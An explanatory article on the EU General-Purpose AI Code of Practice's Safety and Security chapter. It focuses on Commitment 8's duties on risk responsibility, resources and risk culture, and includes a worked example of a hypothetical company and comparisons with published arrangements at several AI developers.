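# Organisational duties in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

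## What the Code is and which legal duties it serves

The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook that developers of large AI models can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. Independent experts wrote it, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for every provider of a general-purpose model, while the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced ones. That chapter, called "the Code" below, contains ten undertakings, called Commitments, and numbered steps that specify them, called Measures. A provider that signs and relies on the Code is called a signatory and answers to the AI Office,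 the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models.

Most of the Commitments concern the model's capabilities, the harm it could cause and the safeguards that reduce that harm. Others concern the company that builds the model, and cover who inside it is responsible for risk, how well it protects its models and whether it reports incidents. Some of these organisational duties have a firmer legal basis than others.

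### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can be built into many different downstream products (SpringLex, *Article 53 Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*). The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives large generative models, which produce text, images, audio or video, as the typical example.

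A smaller group of these models carries systemic risk. Article 3(65) of the Act, in the copy hosted by the Future of Life Institute, defines this as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through either the models' reach or harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the harms the Commission has in mind: incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, models that escape human control, offensive cyber operations, manipulation of people on a harmful scale, and threats to fundamental rights.

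Recital 111 of the Act, reprinted in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, defines "high-impact" capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as those models improve. According to the legal text hosted by Prighter, a model can enter the category through an assessment of its capabilities with technical tools and benchmarks, or through a decision by the Commission, acting on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of experts.

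Because capabilities are hard to measure early, the Act also uses training computation as a proxy. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). A provider can try to rebut this presumption under Article 52 by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk.

The threshold dates from 2023, and the Commission can change it by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one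 and tens of models were about to pass the threshold. *Article 51*, on a site that carries the Act's 2026 amendments, still gives 10^25. If the threshold stays the same, the organisational duties will apply to a growing number of companies, some much smaller than those the drafters had in mind.

Open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties, but Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that these exemptions do not extend to models with systemic risk.

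### The four duties of Article 55

Providers of these models owe four duties under Article 55(1), on top of those that every general-purpose provider owes. RGPD's *Article 55* has the wording of the first two, and The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) puts all four in plain words. The provider must:

- (a) evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
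- (b) assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether they stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use;
- (c) keep track of, document and report serious incidents, the Act's term for events such as a death or a grave disruption of critical infrastructure;
- (d) ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

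The Digital Omnibus on AI, a large package of amendments to the Act in July 2026, left *Article 55* as adopted in 2024. The article is short and does not define "adequate" or "mitigate". It also does not mention boards, budgets or staff, so providers needed something more detailed to work from.

### What a signature does and does not do

Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice that cover at least the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. It also requires the Commission to assess whether a code covers them and to publish the result. Article 55(2) lets a provider rely on such a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, meaning a European technical standard drawn up at the Commission's request.

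Compliance with a harmonised standard gives a provider a legal presumption that it meets the obligations the standard covers, but adherence to the Code does not. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states in its first objective that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. A signatory could therefore carry out every Measure and still, in principle, be found in breach of Article 55. Conversely, missing a Measure is a failure under the Code, but it seems the Commission would still have to connect that failure to one of the four duties before it could treat it as a breach of the law.

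Signatories mainly gain a different relationship with the regulator. The European Commission undertakes in its *General FAQ* to focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code, and describes them as enjoying "increased trust". Bertuzzi (2025) went further in a press report, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, writing that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The FAQ also allows signatories to withdraw at any time.

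A provider that has not signed owes the same four duties, but must show compliance through "alternative adequate means" (Article 55(2)). The FAQ says that the provider should report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they satisfy the Act, for instance with a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the Code. It should also expect more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office initially knows less about it. The suggested gap analysis gives the Code some influence over providers that have not signed, since they may still have to explain, point by point, where their measures differ from it.

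The interpretation of the Code can change without a change to its text. Signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help ensure that the Code is applied coherently. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that at the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office explained that data on how people use a model can form part of monitoring after release. The AI Office also took the position that providers may invoke "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict proof. These clauses compare a model's risk with that of models already available. Changing the text itself takes longer. The AI Office reviews the Code at least every two years, and an updated version would need new signatures.

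### The ten Commitments and their legal bases

The labels in brackets mark the Commitments that concern the organisation and those that carry the evidence to the AI Office.

1. Safety and Security Framework, the signatory's account of how it manages systemic risk across its models (evidence)
2. Systemic risk identification
3. Systemic risk analysis
4. Systemic risk acceptance determination, the decision whether the remaining risk is tolerable
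5. Safety mitigations
6. Security mitigations (organisation)
7. Safety and Security Model Reports, which justify to the AI Office why a particular model's risks are acceptable (evidence)
8. Systemic risk responsibility allocation, which also covers resources and risk culture (organisation)
9. Serious incident reporting (organisation)
10. Additional documentation and transparency (evidence)

Commitments 6 and 9 correspond to duties stated directly in the Act, so a provider may dispute the details of either commitment but not that the law imposes the duty. Article 55(1)(d) requires cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, and Commitment 6 repeats this requirement almost word for word. Article 55(1)(c) requires incident reporting, and Commitment 9 specifies how to do it.

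Commitment 8 has a weaker legal basis, because none of the four duties mentions responsibility, resources or culture. It rests on the general duty in Article 55(1)(b) to assess and mitigate systemic risk, read together with recital 114. Under that recital, providers should assess and mitigate risk continuously, for example through risk-management policies "such as accountability and governance processes". The recital does not mention budgets or culture, and recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but create no obligations of their own.

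The drafters' reading is reasonable. A company can hardly mitigate risk continuously over a model's whole life if nobody in it has the responsibility or the means to do so, and recital (i) of the Code commits signatories to interpreting every Measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. A signatory has therefore largely accepted this reading by signing. A non-signatory, however, could argue that it controls risk well under quite different internal arrangements. The Commission would then have to show that the company had failed to mitigate risk, and the lack of a risk officer would at most suggest such a failure.

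Reporting also has its own legal basis. Samwald and colleagues cite Article 56(5) as well as Article 55(1) for Commitments 1 and 7. Article 56(5) directs the AI Office to aim for regular reports from participants on what they have done and the outcomes. It addresses the AI Office rather than the companies, so regular submission of Frameworks and Model Reports depends considerably on companies having signed the Code.

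### Drafting and signatories

Thirteen independent experts drew up the Code's three chapters, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Nine of them wrote the Safety and Security chapter, as chairs and vice-chairs of three working groups. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the groups, and Schaake's dealt with governance. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the nine say that they have experience in industry, academia and policymaking, and that the Commission appointed them nine months before publication. They issued drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025 and took comments from companies, civil society and academics. Article 56 set a deadline of 2 May 2025, but the final text came ten weeks later, about three weeks before the legal duties began to apply. On 1 August the Commission confirmed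 the Code as an adequate means of demonstrating compliance.

In September 2026 the Commission's page listed 21 signatories of the full code. The best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and the others include Aleph Alpha, Cohere, Black Forest Labs and ServiceNow. The list does not show which signatories carry the duties in this chapter, because a provider with no systemic-risk model, and no plan to build one, can choose to sign the chapter, and the page does not separate such firms from the rest. An earlier copy of the list included a company named Accexible, which the later one omits without explanation. The list of more than 180 organisations that the Commission released in August 2026 is for a different code, on labelling AI-generated content.

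xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed the Safety and Security chapter alone. Its statement, which The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes, credited the Act and the Code with a part that promotes AI safety, but called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach. xAI must therefore demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright by other means, while on safety and security it stands with the full signatories.

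Meta declined to sign in 2025. The Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also lists Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek as non-signatories as of January 2026, and none of the four appears on the September list. The Commission has also looked at companies that have not signed. In late August 2026 it sent requests for information on safety and security measures to more than 30 companies, including Chinese firms, and in October it was reviewing the replies. It has not named the recipients, and Arab 48 notes that a request does not itself establish wrongdoing.

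### When the duties apply

The obligations for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them, through fines or other means, until 2 August 2026. A provider that released a model in the autumn of 2025 therefore owed the Article 55 duties from the day of release, although some news coverage, including in The Star, described the 2026 date as the deadline for compliance.

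Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The deadline depends on when the provider placed the model on the market, which the Act defines as first making it available in the EU. One company can thus have a new model under full enforcement and an older one still in its transition period. The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate part of the Act, but did not change these dates.

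The AI Office also acknowledges in its FAQ that signatories may need time to implement the Code fully, and gives the cybersecurity measures of Commitment 6 as an example. It promises to treat signatories that have not implemented everything immediately after signing as acting in good faith, but sets no end date for this leniency.

### Proportionality and smaller firms

Article 56 requires the measures in a code to be proportionate to the risks, taking into account their severity and probability. The Code applies this principle in recital (c), which ties the degree of scrutiny, and especially the level of detail in documents and reports, to the systemic risk at each point in the model's life. Signatories also do not have to repeat assessments that are still valid. Proportionality can also require more of providers, because under recital (a) appropriate measures will often have to match at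 least the state of the art, unless a provider can conclusively rule out systemic risk with something less advanced.

Company size is a second ground for adjustment. The Code offers simpler ways of complying to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and to small mid-caps (SMCs), the next tier up. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act now defines both by reference to Commission recommendations. An SME has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. The corresponding limits for an SMC are 750 staff, €150 million and €129 million. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), legislators extended several reliefs to SMCs because they grow faster than SMEs yet face similar administrative burdens.

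The Code gives small signatories modest relief. They may shorten their Model Reports to the extent that their size and capacity require, and recital (h) envisages exemptions from some reporting commitments. They may also ask the AI Office for support in giving outside evaluators access to their models. Article 55 has no exemption for small companies, and the test of acceptable risk in Commitment 4 is the same for signatories of every size.

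## Assigning responsibility and resources for systemic risk

Of the organisational commitments, Commitment 8 has the weakest basis in the Act but goes into the most detail about how a company should organise itself. Measure 8.1 covers who is responsible for systemic risk and includes a detailed model arrangement of committees and executive posts. Measure 8.2, which is a few lines long and gives no figures, covers the resources those people receive. Measure 8.3 covers risk culture, meaning the habits and incentives that affect how staff handle risk.

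### Four responsibilities and five levels

Under Measure 8.1, signatories must clearly define responsibilities for managing systemic risk "across all levels of the organisation". Samwald and colleagues name four that every signatory has to cover:

- oversight of the company's processes and measures for assessing and mitigating systemic risk;
- ownership, which means managing the risks themselves, running those processes and directing the response to serious incidents;
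- support and monitoring of the same processes;
- assurance, which means giving the board, or a similar independent body, well-founded confirmation that the processes are adequate, or a warning that they are not.

The Code's glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum, so a signatory may add to this list but may not drop anything from it.

The signatory then divides the responsibilities among five levels. Two belong to the management body, which runs the company (its executive function) and oversees those who run it (its supervisory function). How the two functions are organised depends on national law. A large German company has a separate supervisory board, while an American company usually has a single board of directors, which oversees the officers and often includes the chief executive. An independent council or board can take the supervisory role instead of the management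 body, which accommodates the trusts and non-profit parents that some AI companies have. The other three levels are the operational teams, internal assurance providers such as an internal audit department, and external ones such as third-party auditors.

The Measure requires a company to arrange internal assurance, and external assurance "as appropriate", but it does not require an audit department, since assurance providers appear on the list only "if available". A signatory without one still needs somebody inside the company who can assess the processes and report on them to the board, and the Measure does not specify who that could be. The distribution of responsibility across levels also depends on what suits the company's governance structure and complexity. Many arrangements could therefore satisfy the Measure, but a signatory would have to justify the one it chose.

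### The presumption of fulfilment

To reduce that uncertainty, Measure 8.1 includes a presumption that a company complies if its arrangements satisfy four conditions, one for each responsibility. Three of the conditions have simpler versions for SMEs and SMCs.

| Responsibility | Who must hold it | Simpler version for SMEs and SMCs |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A specific committee of the supervisory function, such as a risk or audit committee, or one or more suitable independent bodies | Primarily one individual member of the supervisory function |
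| Ownership | Executives who also run activities that may give rise to the risk, such as research or product development, and who delegate to operational managers | None |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research, product development or another such activity | At least one individual in the executive function |
| Assurance | A relevant party, such as a head of internal audit, with support from an internal audit function or equivalent, and from external assurance as appropriate | The supervisory function periodically assesses the processes itself, for example by approving the company's assessment of its Framework |

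A signatory must meet all four conditions to benefit from the presumption. One that misses a condition does not automatically breach the Measure, but it must show in its own way that responsibilities are clear and suitably placed, as the basic rule requires. The presumption covers only Measure 8.1, not compliance with the Act.

The conditions apply "as appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models", so an organisation chart would not be enough to verify them. The assurance condition also requires the company's internal assurance activities to be appropriate, which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. The AI Office could therefore deny the presumption to a company that has a head of internal audit if its audits are too shallow for its models.

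### Separating the monitor from research and product

Measure 8.1 is strictest about the executive who supports and monitors risk management. This person "must not also be responsible" for core business activities that may produce systemic risk, such as research and product development. Whoever owns the risk, by contrast, must also run one of those activities. A head of research can therefore own the risk but cannot hold the monitoring role.

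The two requirements complement each other. The person who decides what to train and when to release it has the most direct control over the risk, and ownership stops that person from treating safety as another department's concern. But that person is also under pressure to release the model, and is badly placed to judge whether the checks on their own work are good enough.

The separation also covers the test results on which a release decision depends, because the monitoring executive's task includes conducting risk assessments. The drawback is that the executive then monitors processes that include their own assessments, and only the assurance provider is fully outside them.

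The rule restricts what the monitoring executive may run, but it would not stop the head of research from controlling that executive's budget or influencing their pay. Staff independence and incentives come up only in Measure 8.3, as indicators of a healthy culture. A chief executive presumably cannot be the monitor, since research and product ultimately report to the chief executive.

The separation probably does not apply to SMEs and SMCs. They need at least one individual in the executive function to support and monitor risk management, and the sentence setting out this requirement does not bar that person from other duties. Larger signatories already need at least one executive for the task, so the sentence would not relax the rules for smaller companies unless it lifted the ban on other duties. The Code does not say this explicitly, however, so a small company whose head of research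 monitors her own work would be relying on an inference.

### The three lines model

The arrangement closely follows the "three lines" model, a common way of dividing up risk management in large companies, although Measure 8.1 does not name it. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, describes the version that the Institute of Internal Auditors published in 2020. The first line is the managers who provide products and services and manage the associated risks. The second line is specialists, such as a risk or compliance department, who help and challenge those managers. The third line is internal audit, which assesses the work of the first two lines and reports to the governing body, usually the board of directors. The governing body oversees all three lines. The Code calls these four roles ownership, support and monitoring, assurance, and oversight, respectively.

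More than two years before the Code appeared, Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, proposed how AI companies could apply the model. In his proposal, research leads and product managers have the lowest level of responsibility for risk, and the executive in charge of research or product has ultimate responsibility. In the second line, a chief risk officer is accountable for the risk management process. Both his paper and the Code use the phrase "cascading responsibility structure" for the way responsibility passes down the ranks.

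The Code differs from Schuett's proposal in two places. Schuett has the first line identify risks and estimate their likelihood and severity, whereas the Code's presumption makes the monitoring executive responsible for conducting risk assessments. He also advises against splitting ultimate ownership between two or more executives because this can dilute responsibility, while the Code lets several "suitable members" of the executive function hold that ownership.

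The model's origins are unclear, but it probably dates from the late 1990s or early 2000s. It spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when bank supervisors began to recommend it. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of those familiar with the model said their organisation followed it. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, the figure was 88%. Both surveys questioned auditors, who have a defined role in the model, and measured how widely organisations use it, not how well it works.

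### Evidence for and against the model

Schuett looked for high-quality studies of whether the three lines of defence model reduces risk and found none. The closest evidence concerns only internal audit. A survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany compared audited business units with unaudited ones. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater decline in risk, but the sample is small and the perceived decline may not be real. Other studies link internal audit to stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention. Research on the 500 largest Danish companies associated first-line and second-line practices with better financial performance, but this has little bearing on public safety.

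The indirect evidence is mixed. Companies that used the model have still had scandals, though they may have implemented it badly. The model's popularity counts in its favour, but companies may keep using it only because they already have it. Schuett also doubts that findings from other industries would apply to AI companies, because they do more research and their technology creates a broader range of risks.

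Much of the criticism that he reviews comes from banking. Arndorfer and Minto argued in 2015 that managers who take risks have incentives to put profit first, that risk departments are often too close to those managers and lack the skills to challenge them, and that the quality of audits depends on the individual auditors. Other critics object that several layers of control create a false sense of security, since each layer can assume that another has dealt with the problem. The second line may also not realise that it sees only what the first line chooses to show. Lack of skills and limited access to information look like particular weaknesses at an AI developer, because few people outside the research teams can judge whether a test has revealed everything a model can do.

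The case for the model therefore rests on plausibility, as Schuett acknowledges. Explicit roles can expose a risk that nobody manages, or one that two teams each believe the other is managing. Auditors can find practices that look sound on paper but fail in use. The board also gains a source of information other than the executives it oversees. Schuett responds to the objection that good people matter more than structure by saying that a company needs both. A company that satisfies the Code's four conditions has adopted a respected structure, but the AI Office would still need other evidence that the structure affects decisions.

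### Internal audit

Assurance is probably the most demanding of the four conditions for AI developers. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) uses "internal audit" to mean a specific department that is organisationally independent of senior management, evaluates risk management and governance, and reports directly to the board. The term can mislead because people also use it for any check that a company performs on itself.

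He argues that boards have a limited view of the company because non-executive directors work part-time and depend on information from the executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. A head of internal audit tells the board how far it can trust the chief risk officer's account of how large the risks are. An auditor could, for instance, examine how the company decides which dangerous capabilities to test for, sit in when staff interpret the results, and check whether the company follows its own safety framework. That last check matters because several companies' frameworks commit them to pause if their safeguards are inadequate. A pause is extremely costly, so the people involved have strong incentives to find the safeguards adequate.

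Schuett cites the dispute at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and directors reportedly felt that he had withheld important information from them. Many details are not public, and Schuett finds it hard to tell what an audit function would have changed.

He also warns that audits add friction and could delay a release by weeks or months if they uncover flawed methods. He adds that senior managers often find informal ways to influence formally independent auditors, which is one reason to have external assurance as well, and that few people know both auditing and advanced AI. The 2024 revision of his paper reported that leading AI developers did not seem to have a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit function. He relied on public information and acknowledged that companies might have such structures under other names.

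In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) examined how a company could meet the assurance part of Commitment 8. They found that developers commission outside tests of particular capabilities and obtain security certificates, but saw little evidence that assurance extends to company-wide governance or to compliance with safety frameworks. Measure 8.1 requires assurance about the adequacy of processes and measures, so a signatory that only has its models tested meets just part of the requirement.

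Gomez and colleagues divide audits into three levels. Model audits show dangerous capabilities most directly, but they need scarce specialists, can delay a release, and go out of date quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response, are intermediate in cost and durability. Governance audits, which cover board oversight, release decisions and how concerns are escalated, are the cheapest, and their findings last longest because governance structures seldom change. Schuett is less sure that the findings last, since in his account governance structures at AI developers keep changing too.

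A company can staff its internal audit function itself, outsource it, or employ a head of audit who brings in outside specialists. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in the mixed arrangement, because the company can give insiders and outsiders different levels of access to sensitive information. The Code seems to permit all three, since it accepts an internal audit function "or equivalent". Deciding how often to audit is harder. The paper cites an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days, so about three releases could occur between annual audits. More frequent audits would keep up with releases better but take more of the safety teams' time.

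### A worked example

Larkfield is a hypothetical company with 1,200 employees and one model with systemic risk. Larkfield's head of research, Dr Ames, is also its safety officer and sits on the executive committee. The board has no risk committee. Its audit committee reviews only the accounts, and the full board discusses AI risk twice a year. Outside specialists test each new model for dangerous capabilities and send the results to Ames.

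Larkfield does not meet the oversight condition. The full board's discussions might count as oversight under the basic rule, but the presumption requires a specific committee or a suitable independent body, and the audit committee has no mandate for systemic risk.

Larkfield does best on risk ownership. Ames is an executive and runs research, so she qualifies as a risk owner. Larkfield still has to show that she has delegated responsibility to the managers below her, such as the leads for individual research areas. If every decision still goes to her, the company fails this requirement too.

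Nobody at Larkfield can satisfy the support-and-monitoring condition, because Ames is the only person who monitors risk management. Passing the safety title to her deputy would not help, since the deputy also works in research and is probably not a member of the executive function.

The company also fails the assurance condition. That condition concerns the company's processes, but the outside specialists examine its models. They send their results to the executive whose work is in question instead of to the board.

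Larkfield has not necessarily breached Measure 8.1 by losing the presumption. It could argue that oversight by the full board suits its structure. It could even argue that Ames's two roles are clearly defined, although the AI Office might reply that nobody can meaningfully monitor herself. The lack of internal assurance is the hardest to defend, because internal assurance is one of the four responsibilities in the basic rule.

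To fix the arrangement, the board gives its audit committee a written mandate for systemic risk. Ames gives up the safety title, keeps ownership, and names a responsible manager for each research area. Larkfield appoints a chief risk officer to the executive committee, moves the evaluation team under him, and gives him no part in research or product. It also hires a head of internal audit, who reports to the audit committee and brings in outside specialists for technical work. Larkfield must then describe the allocation in its Framework. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) could serve as a template. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and its sample document for a hypothetical developer has a chapter on risk responsibility with headings for responsibilities, resources and culture.

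If Larkfield had 400 employees and a turnover of €90 million, it would be an SMC and would have less to change. One director could oversee systemic risk, the board could provide assurance by approving the Framework assessment, and Ames could probably keep both posts. The model and its risks would be the same, but fewer independent people would check how the company handles the risks.

### What three signatories have published

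OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published parts of their arrangements. The descriptions below date from 2022 to 2025, before enforcement began, and the companies may have changed their structures since.

OpenAI's arrangements match the oversight condition most clearly. In September 2024 the company made its Safety and Security Committee an independent oversight committee of the board, with authority to delay a release. The arrangements match the support and monitoring condition less clearly. A Safety Advisory Group, drawn from several departments, reviews evidence about dangerous capabilities under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on catastrophic risks. When OpenAI announced the group, Schuett could not tell whether it would become the central risk function that the company seemed to lack. In the 2025 version of the policy, the group makes recommendations and the company's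 leadership decides. An advisory group does not meet the presumption's requirement for an executive with no responsibility for research or product.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove some of the company's directors. The Trust might qualify as an independent body under the oversight condition, but choosing directors is different from overseeing how the company assesses risk. Anthropic's safety policy also required the board to approve changes to the policy, which is closer to what the Code describes.

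The policy also created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer. In October 2024 Anthropic gave this post to Jared Kaplan, who was also its chief science officer. Whether this combination fits the presumption depends on which responsibility the post carries. A senior research role is what the Code requires if the officer owns the risk, but it would probably disqualify him if he is the executive who monitors risk management. The title does not show which responsibility applies, so the company would need to tell the AI Office.

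Google's subsidiary Google DeepMind develops its most advanced models. Google DeepMind's February 2025 safety framework names several internal councils that may review the response when a model approaches a dangerous level of capability. Schuett described one of them, the Responsibility and Safety Council, as mostly concerned with upholding the company's ethical principles. The group has an advantage over younger companies in assurance, because its parent, Alphabet, already seemed to have an internal audit function when Schuett reviewed its filings in 2022. He added that internal audit teams at large technology companies often neglect AI's risks to society. Alphabet, Google and Google DeepMind also each have their own leadership, so it is unclear which of them the Code would treat as the management body.

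### Resources without a minimum

People responsible for managing systemic risk can do little without staff or access to the models, so Measure 8.2 requires signatories to ensure that their management bodies oversee the allocation of resources to everyone with a responsibility under Measure 8.1. These resources must be appropriate for the systemic risks of the signatory's models and include people, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power. The word "include" sets a minimum, so a signatory cannot make up for leaving out one of these by providing more of another. For example, a large evaluation team with too little computing power would not satisfy the Measure.

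Measure 8.2 sets no minimum budget, headcount or share of computing power. It also has no presumption of fulfilment and no relaxation for smaller firms. The AI Office can check fairly easily whether the board oversaw the allocation of resources, for example by reading minutes and budget papers. To show that the resources were inappropriate, it would probably need evidence of the consequences, such as tests that staff could not run or risk posts that stayed vacant for months.

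The duty to allocate resources covers everyone who holds a responsibility, including auditors. Auditors may need access to information more than money. Gomez and colleagues distinguish three kinds of information: structural information, such as policies and organisation charts; internal procedures, operational records and interviews; and technical material, such as logs and code. Technical access improves assurance, but each additional person with access is a security risk. Gomez and colleagues propose tiered access, time limits and secure rooms for viewing sensitive material.

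The lack of numbers is partly a drafting choice. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, March 2025) told readers not to expect key performance indicators in the final version and pointed to stronger reporting commitments instead. One of its drafting principles was that providers should clearly understand how to meet each Measure. The wording on responsibilities achieves this better than the wording on resources.

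The corresponding commitment in the third draft had the same three parts as Commitment 8, plus a sentence that the final Code omits. Signatories were to allocate responsibility and resources "proportionately to, at least, the Signatory's organisational complexity and governance structure", and to the systemic risks of their models. In the final Code, structure and complexity affect only how a company distributes responsibilities, while the standard for resources in Measure 8.2 refers only to risk. Under the draft, a company could have argued that it needed fewer resources because its structure was simple. A signatory now has to base such an argument on the risks of its models, although the general principle of proportionality for smaller firms still applies.

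### Firmer rules for evaluation teams

The Code is much more concrete about the employees who evaluate models before release. Appendix 3.4 sets out what signatories must provide to these teams, and largely the same terms apply to independent external evaluators. The teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk being evaluated. The indicators listed by Samwald and colleagues are a doctorate or equivalent research experience, authorship of a recognised evaluation method, or three years' work in a relevant field.

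The teams must also have adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safety measures, because safeguards can hide what a model can do. They need relevant information, such as training data and earlier test results. They must have enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated test runs, and they need engineers who can find software faults that would make a model look less capable than it is.

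The appendix gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for designing, running and analysing evaluations, for most risks and methods. If a company releases a major model every 110 days, that is about a quarter of the working days between releases. The figure is not a strict minimum, but a signatory that allowed only five days would have a large gap to explain. The appendix requires only "adequate" staff and computing power for evaluations, and the Code sets no comparable benchmark for risk officers or auditors.

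### Checking a resource promise

OpenAI's experience shows that pledging a specific amount of computing power does not ensure that a safety team receives it. In July 2023 the company pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on keeping AI systems much smarter than humans under control. A new team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike would do the work. In May 2024 both men left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors.

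The pledge was more specific than anything in Measure 8.2, but outsiders could not verify it because OpenAI did not publish how much computing power it had or how much the team used. The pledge also promised a share of a fixed stock, and Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train leading models grows four to five times a year. If OpenAI's total had grown fourfold each year, 20% of the 2023 stock would have been 5% of the total after one year and about 1% after two. OpenAI could then have kept the pledge while giving safety research a small and falling share of its computing power.

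The AI Office could check a pledge like this if it had access to internal records. Companies track how they use their processors, so the office could compare what a team requested, received and used. It would also need to know whether the board saw those figures, because Measure 8.2 gives the board the task of overseeing the allocation.

Staff are easier to count. In August 2026 Anthropic transferred about 150 engineers internally, and payroll records and organisation charts from before and after such a move would show who changed teams. To judge whether the transfer counts towards Measure 8.2, the AI Office would also need to know whether the receiving teams hold a responsibility under Measure 8.1, whether the engineers have relevant skills, and how long they will stay. It would also want to know which teams they left, because moving people from one safety task to another does not increase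 the total number of staff working on safety.

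## Promoting a healthy risk culture

Measure 8.3, the last part of Commitment 8, requires signatories to "promote a healthy risk culture" and to take appropriate measures so that everyone with a responsibility under Measure 8.1 takes a "reasoned and balanced approach to systemic risk". It addresses how people behave when a test result threatens a launch, which reporting lines and computing budgets do not determine. Even if a company has a chief risk officer and a large evaluation team, an engineer may keep a worrying finding to herself because the last colleague who delayed a release missed a promotion.

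### The duty and its examples

The duty to promote a healthy risk culture covers the whole organisation, while the requirement to take a reasoned and balanced approach applies to people with assigned responsibilities, from directors to operational managers and auditors. The Code defines neither phrase. A reasoned approach presumably means that people can give grounds for their conclusions. A balanced approach cannot mean avoiding all risk, because the chapter refers only to discouraging "excessive systemic-risk-taking" and encouraging "an unbiased assessment". An evaluator who exaggerated dangers would also be biased.

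The Measure lists seven indicators of a healthy risk culture under the words "Examples of indicators" and joins them with "and/or", so the list sets no minimum, unlike the list of resources in Measure 8.2. A signatory could rely on other practices, such as blame-free reviews of failed tests or a rota of staff assigned to argue against each release. It should be ready to explain its choice, since Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep justifications for the best practices or more innovative measures they rely on.

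Summaries can make the Code seem stricter than it is. The Future of Life Institute's overview, for instance, lists whistleblower protections among what signatories must ensure. Employers in the EU do have to provide such protections, but this duty comes from whistleblower law, not Measure 8.3.

The flexibility also has a disadvantage for signatories. Measure 8.3 has no presumption of fulfilment, so a company that could point to all seven indicators might still fail to fulfil the measure if the people responsible for risk made reckless decisions.

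### Evidence for each indicator

The Code does not specify what records a company should keep to prove that it meets any of the seven indicators. The table suggests some, and lists ways a company could appear to meet each one without doing so in practice.

| Indicator | Record that would show it | How a company could meet it on paper alone | What would expose this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the Framework to staff | Talks and messages to staff, and leaders' decisions when the Framework stood in the way of a plan | The chief executive sends one email a year | Staff cannot explain what the Framework requires in their own work |
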